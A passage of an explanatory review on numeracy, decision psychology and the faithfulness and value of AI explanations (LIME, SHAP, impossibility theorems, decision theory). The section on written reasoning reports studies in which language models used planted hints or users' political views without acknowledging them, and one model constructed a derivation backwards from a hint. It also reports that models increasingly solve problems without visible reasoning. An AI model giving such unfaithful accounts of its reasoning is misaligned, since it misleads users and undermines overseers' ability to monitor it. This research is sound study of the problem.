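People differ in how well they understand numbers. Reyna and Brainerd distinguish objective numeracy, which tests measure using problems with right answers, from subjective numeracy, which is how good people think they are with numbers. The two correlate only moderately, and people with low ability are often overconfident. Educated people can also misjudge numbers. In one study, judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months instead of years.

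In the Information Tracer experiment, participants with higher objective numeracy reported the tool's figures more accurately. They also said they could make better sense of its output, as did participants with more confidence in their mathematical ability. Neither trait predicted how well people said they could explain how the tool produced its output, once the analysis controlled for the other traits. People who found the output easier to make sense of were better at telling the links apart, whether or not they had read the bottom line. Numeracy had no significant direct association with the link ratings, so any benefit from numeracy seems to have come through understanding the output. But the researchers looked for this last pattern only after seeing the other results, and it relies on self-ratings.

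The earlier study by Gleaves and colleagues found something similar in the 38 users who had also completed a personality questionnaire. A combined score for numeracy and cognitive reflection predicted how well users could make sense of the results, but no trait predicted how well they could explain where the results came from. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive answer. For example, a standard test item asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

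In both studies, people's claimed expertise was a poor guide to their test performance. In the small study, self-rated data science skill correlated with self-rated numeracy but not with performance on the mathematical tests. In the larger one, people who reported more data science experience scored lower on objective numeracy and cognitive reflection, yet rated their own mathematical ability higher. A system that set its level of technical detail by asking users how expert they were could easily give the most detail to people unable to use it.

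### Rival accounts

Other schools of psychology describe the step from output to decision differently and give different advice about explanations. The Information Tracer experiment cannot show which is right, since all of them would predict that people do better once they know what a high score means.

The heuristics-and-biases tradition of Tversky and Kahneman treats intuition as a set of mental shortcuts that often work but cause systematic errors. In many versions, slow deliberation can catch these errors, so numerate and reflective people should make fewer of them. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* cites supporting work by Peters and colleagues in which less numerate people showed larger framing effects. *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation* also found that more numerate people made better choices between gambles and safe options, but only when the gamble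 had the higher expected value. The results for the accountants are a problem for this tradition, as are those for the students in the same study, among whom higher cognitive reflection scores went with larger framing effects. If intuition causes the errors, a system should encourage users to slow down and calculate. But according to fuzzy-trace theory, a doctor who calculates carefully but has the wrong idea of what is at stake will still prescribe badly.

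Fuzzy-trace theory also has trouble explaining framing effects. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave framing problems to 1,697 US adults. With the usual wording, participants took the gamble in 24% of choices about gains and 48% of choices about losses. Some participants instead saw complete descriptions, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". The theory predicts no framing effect in this case because the categorical comparisons cancel out, but participants still took the gamble in 25% of choices about gains and 35% of choices about losses. Three versions of the theory predicted the choices reasonably well overall, but none could account for this remaining gap. A model that allowed for degrees of good and bad did better. People may therefore use categories but make choices that are less all-or-nothing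 than "some" and "none" suggest.

Researchers who study ecological rationality see simple rules as well suited to the environments where people use them. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes the recognition heuristic, by which a person who recognises only one of two options picks that one. Like someone relying on gist, the person stops as soon as something distinguishes the options, but they rely on a single cue, which may be unrelated to what the options mean.

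Naturalistic decision making, a field associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, studies experienced people at work, such as fire commanders. They often recognise a situation as a familiar type and act on the first workable option without comparing alternatives. Broniatowski agrees that expert intuition can be good, but regards recognition as a rote process that lacks the insight of gist. That description is partisan, because recognising a situation in Klein's model includes knowing what to expect and which goals are realistic, which is close to what Broniatowski means by a gist. The two accounts differ more clearly on AI advice. If experts work by recognition, a nurse who has seen hundreds of similar patients may gain more from the details of the case than from being told what the score means.

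Sensemaking research describes a longer process, in which people fit the facts into a frame, such as a story or a provisional diagnosis, use it to decide what to look for next, and revise it when something does not fit. Broniatowski cites a related theory of juries, in which jurors first build a causal story from the evidence and then match it to a verdict. On this account, an explanation of how a model works can be valuable because it helps people build a frame. The doctor who learned that asthma lowered the pneumonia score needed a causal story about intensive treatment to make sense of the score. Fuzzy-trace theory can also account for this example, because causal stories can help people extract a gist. But it gives less reason to expect that explaining the mechanism will usually help, and for a doctor with two minutes per patient, it seems safer not to expect that.

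### Language models and verbatim detail

Broniatowski wrote in 2021 that algorithms are "verbatim by their very nature", so people could supply the meaning that algorithms lack. The claim fits a fixed formula like the antibiotic model's. Deep neural networks were already a harder case in 2021 because they form abstract representations. Broniatowski answered that the networks build these from more concrete representations, layer by layer, whereas people form both in parallel.

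The claim is harder to defend for language models. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects in language models that varied from one scenario to another. The paper takes this variation as proof that the models were not just repeating the published literature on framing, and argues that they had absorbed human heuristics along with human language. Rewording a problem without changing its numbers can change a language model's answer, though it would not affect the antibiotic model.

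This does not show that language models encode gist as people do. Prospect theory, which the paper uses to explain its results, explains framing effects by how people value gains and losses, without relying on gist. A model could also learn the pattern from human choices described in its training text. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five leading models on tasks involving uncertainty, risk and changing rules, and found that they decided almost optimally but learned differently from people.

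A direct test would look for separate traces of wording (verbatim memory) and meaning (gist memory), as memory researchers do with lists of words. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) examines several human memory effects in language models, including false memories, but leaves the trade-off between verbatim and gist memory for future work. Some developers design systems to extract the gist of a text as an intermediate step. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (2025) describes such systems, including ReadAgent, which imitates how people read long documents.

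Broniatowski's statement is out of date as a description of what people receive, though it is still partly right about mechanism, because a language model also runs fixed numerical operations on its input. A language model can turn a 7.6% chance of bacterial infection into "almost certainly viral" or "a bacterial infection cannot be ruled out", and both are fair summaries. A doctor who sees only the summary gets a category that may reflect someone else's priorities, and doesn't have the number needed to choose a different one.

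## Whether an explanation describes the model, and what readers take from it

A person or a program turns the calculation behind a risk score into an explanation, and a doctor then draws a conclusion from that explanation. Information can be lost or distorted at either step, so the doctor can read carefully and still be misled by an inaccurate explanation, or can draw a false conclusion from an accurate one.

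Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that actually produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It can omit everything else, so a faithful explanation of a very large model could be short.

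Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the text beside the refusal gives low income as the reason, that explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Explaining the "wolf" label by the snow is faithful, because the label did depend on it, but implausible, because snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

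People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but they have to test the model to judge whether the explanation is faithful to it. The usual test is to change a factor the explanation cites and see whether the output changes. If the model refuses an applicant at every level of income, income did not cause the refusal, even if an explanation that cites it sounds sensible.

### Explanations fitted after the fact

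LIME and SHAP scores are approximations. LIME usually fits a linear formula around the case, which is accurate only where the model is roughly linear.

The one-line loan rule refuses anyone whose credit score is below 640 and whose instalment exceeds 20% of their monthly income. An applicant has a credit score of 630 and an instalment of 21% of income. If LIME varies the instalment only between 20.5% and 21.5%, the recommendation never changes, so the instalment gets an importance score of zero. If LIME varies it between 15% and 27%, the instalment looks important. Both results describe the rule correctly within the range tested.

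SHAP has a similar difficulty because it measures contributions against a baseline, meaning one or more comparison cases. It switches the facts one by one from the baseline's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. Suppose the baseline is a borrower with a credit score of 700 and an instalment of 15%. The rule refuses only once both facts have been switched, so SHAP attributes half of the refusal to each. If the baseline borrower has a score of 600 instead, SHAP attributes all of the refusal to the instalment. A loan officer would therefore see two quite different explanations for the same model and applicant, depending only on the baseline.

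Boris Babic of the University of Toronto considers this a fatal weakness. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, he imagines a judge who denies parole and a court clerk who explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk's explanation fits the decision, but so would many others. The comparison is a little unfair to LIME, which changes the inputs and observes what happens, whereas the clerk never sees how the judge treats prisoners wearing other colours. But Babic is right that an explanation can fit an output without being the only one that does.

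### What the impossibility theorem proves

People often use attributions to predict how changing an input would affect the output, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably do this. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's responses to small input changes along a path from a baseline to the case being explained.

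These methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

Completeness alone shows the problem in a model with one input. In this example, the applicant has a credit score of 600, the baseline borrower has a score of 700, and each model gives a probability of approval.

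| | Approval at 600 (the applicant) | Approval at 620 | Approval at 700 (the baseline) | Attribution to credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 44% | 60% | −20 points |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 60% | −20 points |
| Model C | 40% | 44% | 40% | 0 points |

The attribution is the applicant's figure minus the baseline's. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although gaining 20 points of credit score helps the applicant under A and hurts under B. A small improvement by the applicant has the same effect under A and C, but the two models get different attributions. A reader who took C's attribution of zero to mean that the credit score makes no difference would be wrong.

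The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls as one input increases near the case, and has only the attribution to go on. Let specificity be the user's probability of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity the probability of being right when it falls, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

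A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof shows that any behaviour near the case can occur in some model together with any attribution. This is possible because the model's outputs further from the case, where the baseline lies, can be adjusted to give the required total.

The theorem applies only if the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about, the input can take many values, and the range of possible models is rich enough to include such bends, as it is for ordinary neural networks. It does not apply if the user knows that the model is a straight-line formula, and most attribution methods describe such a model correctly. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on real models.

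Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did better on tables of data. On images, every method was close to chance, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input, and people seldom ask about single pixels.

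*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for very simple functions in which one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running the model many times with the input changed. For example, a bank can enter a credit score of 620 to see what the model outputs at that score.

### What written reasoning leaves out

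Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, which makes it harder to notice when a plausible explanation is not faithful to how the model produced its answer. Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues cite this as an explanation that omits part of the real process.

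Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue in the prompt. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should presumably mention it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

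*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models. But when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted six kinds of hint in prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a step that would lead to that answer.

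*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a false claim that they had previously given the hinted answer only 35.5% of the time.

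These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different automated classifier put Young's overall figure at 82.6%, and for hints attributed to a Stanford professor it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. No single number can describe how faithful a model is, but every model omitted some of the cues that had changed its answers.

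A user who reads only the final answer may learn even less about the hint. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but it could also be missing because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

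Cues can also come from the user's own files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as emails revealing political views, and then asked for advice on matters like a county vote on resettling refugees. They counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Someone whose assistant reads their email could therefore get their own opinion back as independent advice, with no sign of this in the reasoning.

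Some researchers think that cue-based tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation is selective, and a model might use a hint to choose between two answers while its written steps still help produce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests may overstate the problem and that an explanation need not cover every computation. But omitting a factor that changed the answer matters to someone relying on the advice.

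Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code whose two parameters were named "max" and "min" but were not used as a maximum and minimum. The model misstated the range of results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The misleading names are therefore a well-supported explanation of the error, although the test reveals little about the model's internal computation.

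Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effects of such changes better than reading the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the prompt feature and the resulting behaviour, but almost never identified the first as the cause of the second.

Visible reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve.

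People are unreliable about their own reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out their reasons from common beliefs about what influences such choices. A model that describes carrying the one may be doing something similar, since people usually explain addition that way. But researchers can rerun a model on the same question without the cue, whereas a shopper can't choose again without remembering the first choice.

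### How readers interpret a heatmap

Even a faithful explanation affects readers only through what they conclude from it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting the AI to reach the same answer they would, then compare its heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and the reader must guess whether a classifier labelled it "toaster" or "quill". For each label, the theory multiplies the reader's initial belief by

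e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Similarity measures how closely the classifier's heatmap matches the one the reader would have drawn for that label, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the match gets worse. The results are then scaled to add up to 100%. Say the reader starts out 70% sure of "toaster" and 30% sure of "quill", the similarity is 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill", and λ is 5. The factors are e^(−3.5) and e^(−1), and the reader's belief in "toaster" falls to about 16%.

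To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked one group of participants to mark the parts of 89 images that mattered for each label. Other participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given each image, with or without seeing the classifier's heatmap. Without heatmaps, people guessed that the classifier was right 73% of the time, although it was wrong on 59 of the 89 images. The theory's predictions had a correlation of .86 with the guesses of people who saw heatmaps, and were more accurate than predictions that ignored the heatmaps.

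Heatmaps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, but slightly less accurate when it was right. On 33 of the images, people did worse with the heatmap than without it. The average gain of 8 points reflects the classifier's unusually high share of errors. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, heatmaps would lower overall accuracy by about one point. Participants were also predicting the classifier's answer rather than the correct one.

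If people read heatmaps this way, they cannot tell when one is unfaithful. A heatmap centred on the toaster will reassure them even if the classifier relied on the kitchen counter. A faithful heatmap may also make them doubt a correct answer if it shows that the classifier used features a person would not.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers also use explanations to answer questions they cannot settle. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the applicant's score would change as one fact varied.

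All nine participants could read what the explanations showed. But four also took a negative attribution as evidence of how the score would change if that fact changed. One reasoned that facts with negative attributions must be too low and should be increased. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this kind of inference unreliable. Seven assumed that the facts changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked the facts by the shape of their curves and expected the same curves to hold for other applicants.

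Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to keep to the explanation they found most intuitive and to treat any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the appropriate explanation on request did not reliably help either, because it never explained why their earlier inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question, says why, and offers one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either attributions or curves. The correct answer to six of the ten test questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

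| | Recognised unanswerable questions: attributions | Recognised unanswerable questions: curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only states the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People took the test without the chatbot, so they had to remember what they had learned. Users of the Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (80.4% against 67.6% for attributions), which suggests that they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice may account for part of the gain, since the Navigator group spent about 16 minutes on the study and the group without a chatbot spent about 10. Even after this training, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

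The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, despite large differences in what they had understood. People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP explanations of single cases to try to understand a whole model. The participants' confidence in their understanding fell when the researchers examined it, a check that people don't get in ordinary use.

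Technical training does not fully protect people from misreading explanations. Xuan and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues, who found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists, and Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of attributions conflicted with the methods' assumptions.

### Whether one decision requires a faithful explanation

Someone deciding a single case may not need a faithful explanation, which matters if explanations are often unfaithful and readers misunderstand even the faithful ones. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions, and care instead about whether the explanation helps the person check the answer. Babic reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI systems to prescription drugs. Patients take these drugs without knowing how they work because regulators require evidence about them, and Babic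 suggests that people could trust AI systems on the same basis.

The pneumonia model complicates the comparison with drugs. Its low scores for asthma patients would have looked accurate when tested on past records, because those patients had died less often. A trial of what happened when doctors acted on the scores might have exposed the danger, and drug regulators require such trials. Without one, the doctor needed to know that asthma lowered the score, and a plausible explanation that left out asthma would have been worse than no explanation.

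How much faithfulness matters depends on how the person uses the explanation. Suppose a heatmap marks a spot on a chest X-ray, and the radiologist looks there and sees a tumour. The tumour is a good reason for the diagnosis whether or not the model relied on it. But if the spot is unclear, the radiologist may take the heatmap as a sign that the model based its diagnosis on the lung. That conclusion is safe only if the heatmap is faithful, because the model might have relied on a watermark that one hospital prints on its images. A SHAP score of zero for the watermark would not rule this out. Rerunning the model with the watermark removed would be a much better test, but a radiologist reading one scan can seldom do this.

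## How much information an explanation can add

An explanation may not improve a decision even if it describes the model faithfully and the reader understands it perfectly, because the facts of the case may already contain all the information the explanation provides. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to prove this for an ideal decision-maker. Any benefit from explanations must therefore come from how real people and situations differ from that ideal.

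### The argument for no gain

The argument has three premises:

- The system computes the explanation from the input and the model's prediction, and from nothing else.
- The decider sees the input and the prediction.
- The decider knows how inputs of this kind relate to outcomes, draws the right conclusion from what they see, and picks the best action.

If all three hold, the explanation cannot improve the decision. For example, a heatmap on an X-ray comes from running a fixed procedure on the image and the model's answer. An ideal radiologist with the image already knows everything it indicates about the patient, so the heatmap adds nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* made this point earlier in a footnote.

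To state the result exactly, let *s* be the true state (such as whether the patient is ill), *a* the action, *u*(*a*, *s*) the payoff, and *V* whatever the decider sees before acting. Then

benchmark: *R*(*V*) = E<sub>*v*</sub> [ max<sub>*a*</sub> E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v* ) ]

baseline: *R*(∅) = max<sub>*a*</sub> E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

value of information: Δ = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅)

E stands for an average. For the benchmark, the ideal decider chooses the best action for each observation they might see, and the formula averages the payoffs, weighting each by how often its observation occurs. For the baseline, the decider sees nothing about the individual case and has to choose the same action for every case.

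### A biopsy decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the example of a doctor who must decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not performing one scores 0.5 either way. The numbers are artificial, since missing the disease gets the same score as leaving a healthy patient alone, but they give a simple rule, which is to perform the biopsy if the chance of disease is above 50%.

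Suppose a scan reads "high" in 30% of patients, and 80% of those patients are ill. About 8.6% of the other patients are ill, so the disease affects 30% of patients overall.

| Decision rule | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everybody | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Biopsy only patients with a "high" scan | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.59 |

Without the scan, the doctor does best by biopsying nobody, for an average of 0.50. With it, the best average is 0.59, so the scan is worth 0.09. If a model then scores the scan and a program explains the score, the ideal doctor still averages 0.59.

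The value of the scan depends on the payoffs as well as on its accuracy. If leaving a patient alone had a payoff of 0.9, the doctor should never perform a biopsy, because even a "high" scan means only an 80% chance of disease. The scan would then be worth nothing, and no explanation could help a doctor who already knew to leave every patient alone. If the payoff were 0.3, the scan would be worth 0.15. When people can't agree on the payoffs, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the value for a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest value.

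They also estimated the value of information from real hospital records and chest X-rays, with heart dysfunction as the disease and the same payoff of 0.5 for no biopsy. An ideal decider would gain about 0.12 from the patient's data, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. They recommend doing this calculation before any trial of an explanation, because a result near zero means that telling cases apart hardly matters in the chosen task.

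### Why the ideal decider gains nothing

The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other by discarding detail or adding random noise, without knowing the true state. For example, a blurred photocopy of a scan is a garbling of the scan. According to the theorem, the original signal is worth at least as much as the garbling in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs. This is because anyone with the scan could make the photocopy and then do whatever they would have done with the photocopy alone.

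Let *X* be the input, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation. Anyone with *X* and *Ŷ* can produce all three by running the explanation program, so *X*, *Ŷ* and *Z* together are worth no more than *X* and *Ŷ*. Anyone with all three can throw *Z* away, so they are worth no less either. Therefore

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

This proof doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful. Even a perfect account of the model doesn't help an ideal decider, and a false one does no harm, because they know how the program produces the explanation.

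The same reasoning applies to the prediction. A model computes its prediction from the input, so an ideal decider who has the whole input gains nothing from the prediction either, and *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*) = *R*(*X*). Plenty of people still decide better with AI predictions, so the theorem does not imply that predictions or explanations are useless. It does imply that an explanation supplies no new evidence about the patient. If an explanation helps, it does so by making up for something that the person could not see, did not know or failed to work out.

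### What an imperfect doctor can gain

A doctor who cannot tell a "high" scan from the others, does not trust the model's score, and so biopsies nobody averages 0.50. If a heatmap draws attention to the shadow that makes a scan "high", and the doctor then recognizes half of these scans without mistaking any others for them, the average rises to 0.545. If the doctor recognizes nine in ten, it rises to 0.581, and no explanation can take it above 0.59.

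A doctor can also do worse than the baseline. One who recognizes half of the "high" scans but mistakes a fifth of the others for "high" averages about 0.487, and would do better by ignoring scans. One who biopsies everybody averages 0.30. An explanation that persuaded this doctor to stop would raise the average by 0.20, more than twice what the scan is worth to an ideal decider. But telling the doctor that only 30% of patients are ill would have the same effect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard a gain of this size as a sign of a badly designed experiment.

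The doctor who misreads scans could also reach 0.59 by following the model's score without an explanation. An explanation therefore has to improve on what the person would do with the prediction alone. Here, it can help only if the doctor would otherwise have ignored or misused the score.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways a decider can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed decider takes in a noisy version of the input, like the doctor who misses the shadow. A misoptimizing decider forms the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this person judge whether the prediction is right, and so decide when to adopt it instead of working out their own answer. An uninformed decider does not know how the input or the prediction relates to the disease. Highlighting the shadow is useless to this person, who does not know what a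 shadow means. They need a direct statement about the outcome, such as the chance that the prediction is correct.

To measure the room for improvement, the researchers first collect the decisions people make without the explanation. They then calculate how well an ideal decider could do knowing only those decisions, and subtract this from the benchmark. The difference measures the information in the case that people are not yet using. An explanation that is highly informative by itself can still add nothing if people have already noticed what it shows.

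### People who cannot see the whole input

The assumption that the decider sees the input is often false. A child-protection specialist may have years of records on a family and only a few minutes to read them. A list of the facts that most affected the risk score could reveal an earlier referral that the specialist would otherwise have missed. The explanation would then give the specialist new evidence, even though that evidence was already in the file.

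In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that only chooses which facts to show and makes no prediction. They simulated a buyer trying to accurately estimate 44 characteristics, including price, of each of 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The buyer knows how these characteristics usually go together and uses the ones shown to estimate the rest. The algorithm may never show the price.

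| What the simulated buyer sees | Remaining error (1 = no facts shown) |
|---|---|
| The same ten facts for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten facts chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 facts other than the price | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen facts were better than all 43. An ideal decision-maker would do at least as well with all 43, because extra information would never harm them. The simulated buyer is naive in that they take each fact at face value and do not ask why the algorithm chose it.

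A small example from the paper, adapted here to housing, shows how a true statement can mislead such a reader. Suppose a flat may be damp, noisy or neither, but never both, and the three cases are equally likely. The buyer starts by giving each fault a one-in-three chance. If the flat has neither fault and the algorithm reports only that it is not damp, the naive buyer raises the chance of noise to one in two. The squared error of the buyer's beliefs rises from 2/9 to 1/4, so no report would have been better. A sophisticated buyer, who knows that the algorithm always reports a fault when there is one, would conclude from the absence of a report that the flat has neither.

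The housing figures overstate how well the algorithm would work in practice, because it selected the facts about each home using the actual price. For instance, it could leave out a large garage that would have made the buyer guess too high. A tool for real buyers would have to rely on a predicted price, and when the prediction was wrong, it would select facts that supported the error. The buyers were also simulated. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a longer explanation is always safer, since a real reader of a feature attribution may also fail to ask why some facts are missing.

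### People who know something the model does not

A doctor may have noticed that a patient is confused, a fact that is not in the model's data. Such private information does not by itself make an explanation useful, because an ideal doctor who sees both the model's input and the patient can still work out everything in the explanation. But if the doctor does not know what the input was, a description of it is useful because it shows whether the model has already taken the confusion into account.

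Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested this with people who predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, which raised their errors by 20% to 61%. For example, if the algorithm predicts sales of 500 and a shop manager knows of a festival that will add 80, the best prediction is 580. But if the manager underestimates ordinary sales and so predicts 400, averaging gives 450, which is lower than the algorithm's prediction even though the festival will increase sales.

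Telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they were not told how it weighed those facts. This helped because they had not known which facts it used. Teaching them to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information reduced errors by 34%.

Researchers can check for private information by testing whether people's decisions improve predictions that already use all of the model's input. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for chest X-rays. Combining radiologists' reports with any of the five image models tested gave better predictions than either gave alone. The radiologists may have known more about the patients or seen more in the images than the models did, but the comparison cannot distinguish the two.

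### People who lack the model's knowledge

The most demanding premise is that the decider knows how inputs relate to outcomes. A loan officer can see all six facts about an application and have only a rough idea of how often such borrowers default. The model has learned this from thousands of past loans, so its prediction gives the officer new information. An explanation by example also adds information by showing how similar borrowers fared, although an ideal decider would already know their default rate.

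In an online experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues deliberately created this kind of ignorance. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six facts each, then to revise their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Two of the facts, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had altered scales, so participants could see the numbers but could not tell what they meant. One model used all six facts, and another, almost equally accurate, used only the four that people could understand.

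With the six-fact model, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores made no difference (5.88 points). A third group saw the SHAP scores with highlighting on the facts through which the model added most to what people already knew. The researchers had identified these facts from an earlier group's estimates. The third group's error fell by 6.94 points. With the four-fact model, which had less to add, the same kind of display reduced error by only 5.31 points.

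This supports the theory, since the explanation helped when it concerned information people were missing. But Guo, Wu and colleagues built the gap in knowledge into the task as a proof of concept, and real gaps are harder to find. People also gained six points from the prediction, and the best explanation added only about one more. The highlighting may have encouraged people to move closer to the model's figure without teaching them anything about Feature X.

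People can also leave much of a prediction's information unused. The same researchers reanalysed judgments by 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine or faked. An ideal decider could get about 65% of the available value from the model's predictions, but only 15% from people's unaided judgments and about 30% from the judgments people made after seeing the predictions.

### Information that takes work to extract

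An ideal decider also has unlimited time and computing power. In standard information theory, processing a signal can never add information to it, which is the same idea as Blackwell's garbling. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute, and shows that processing can create information under this definition.

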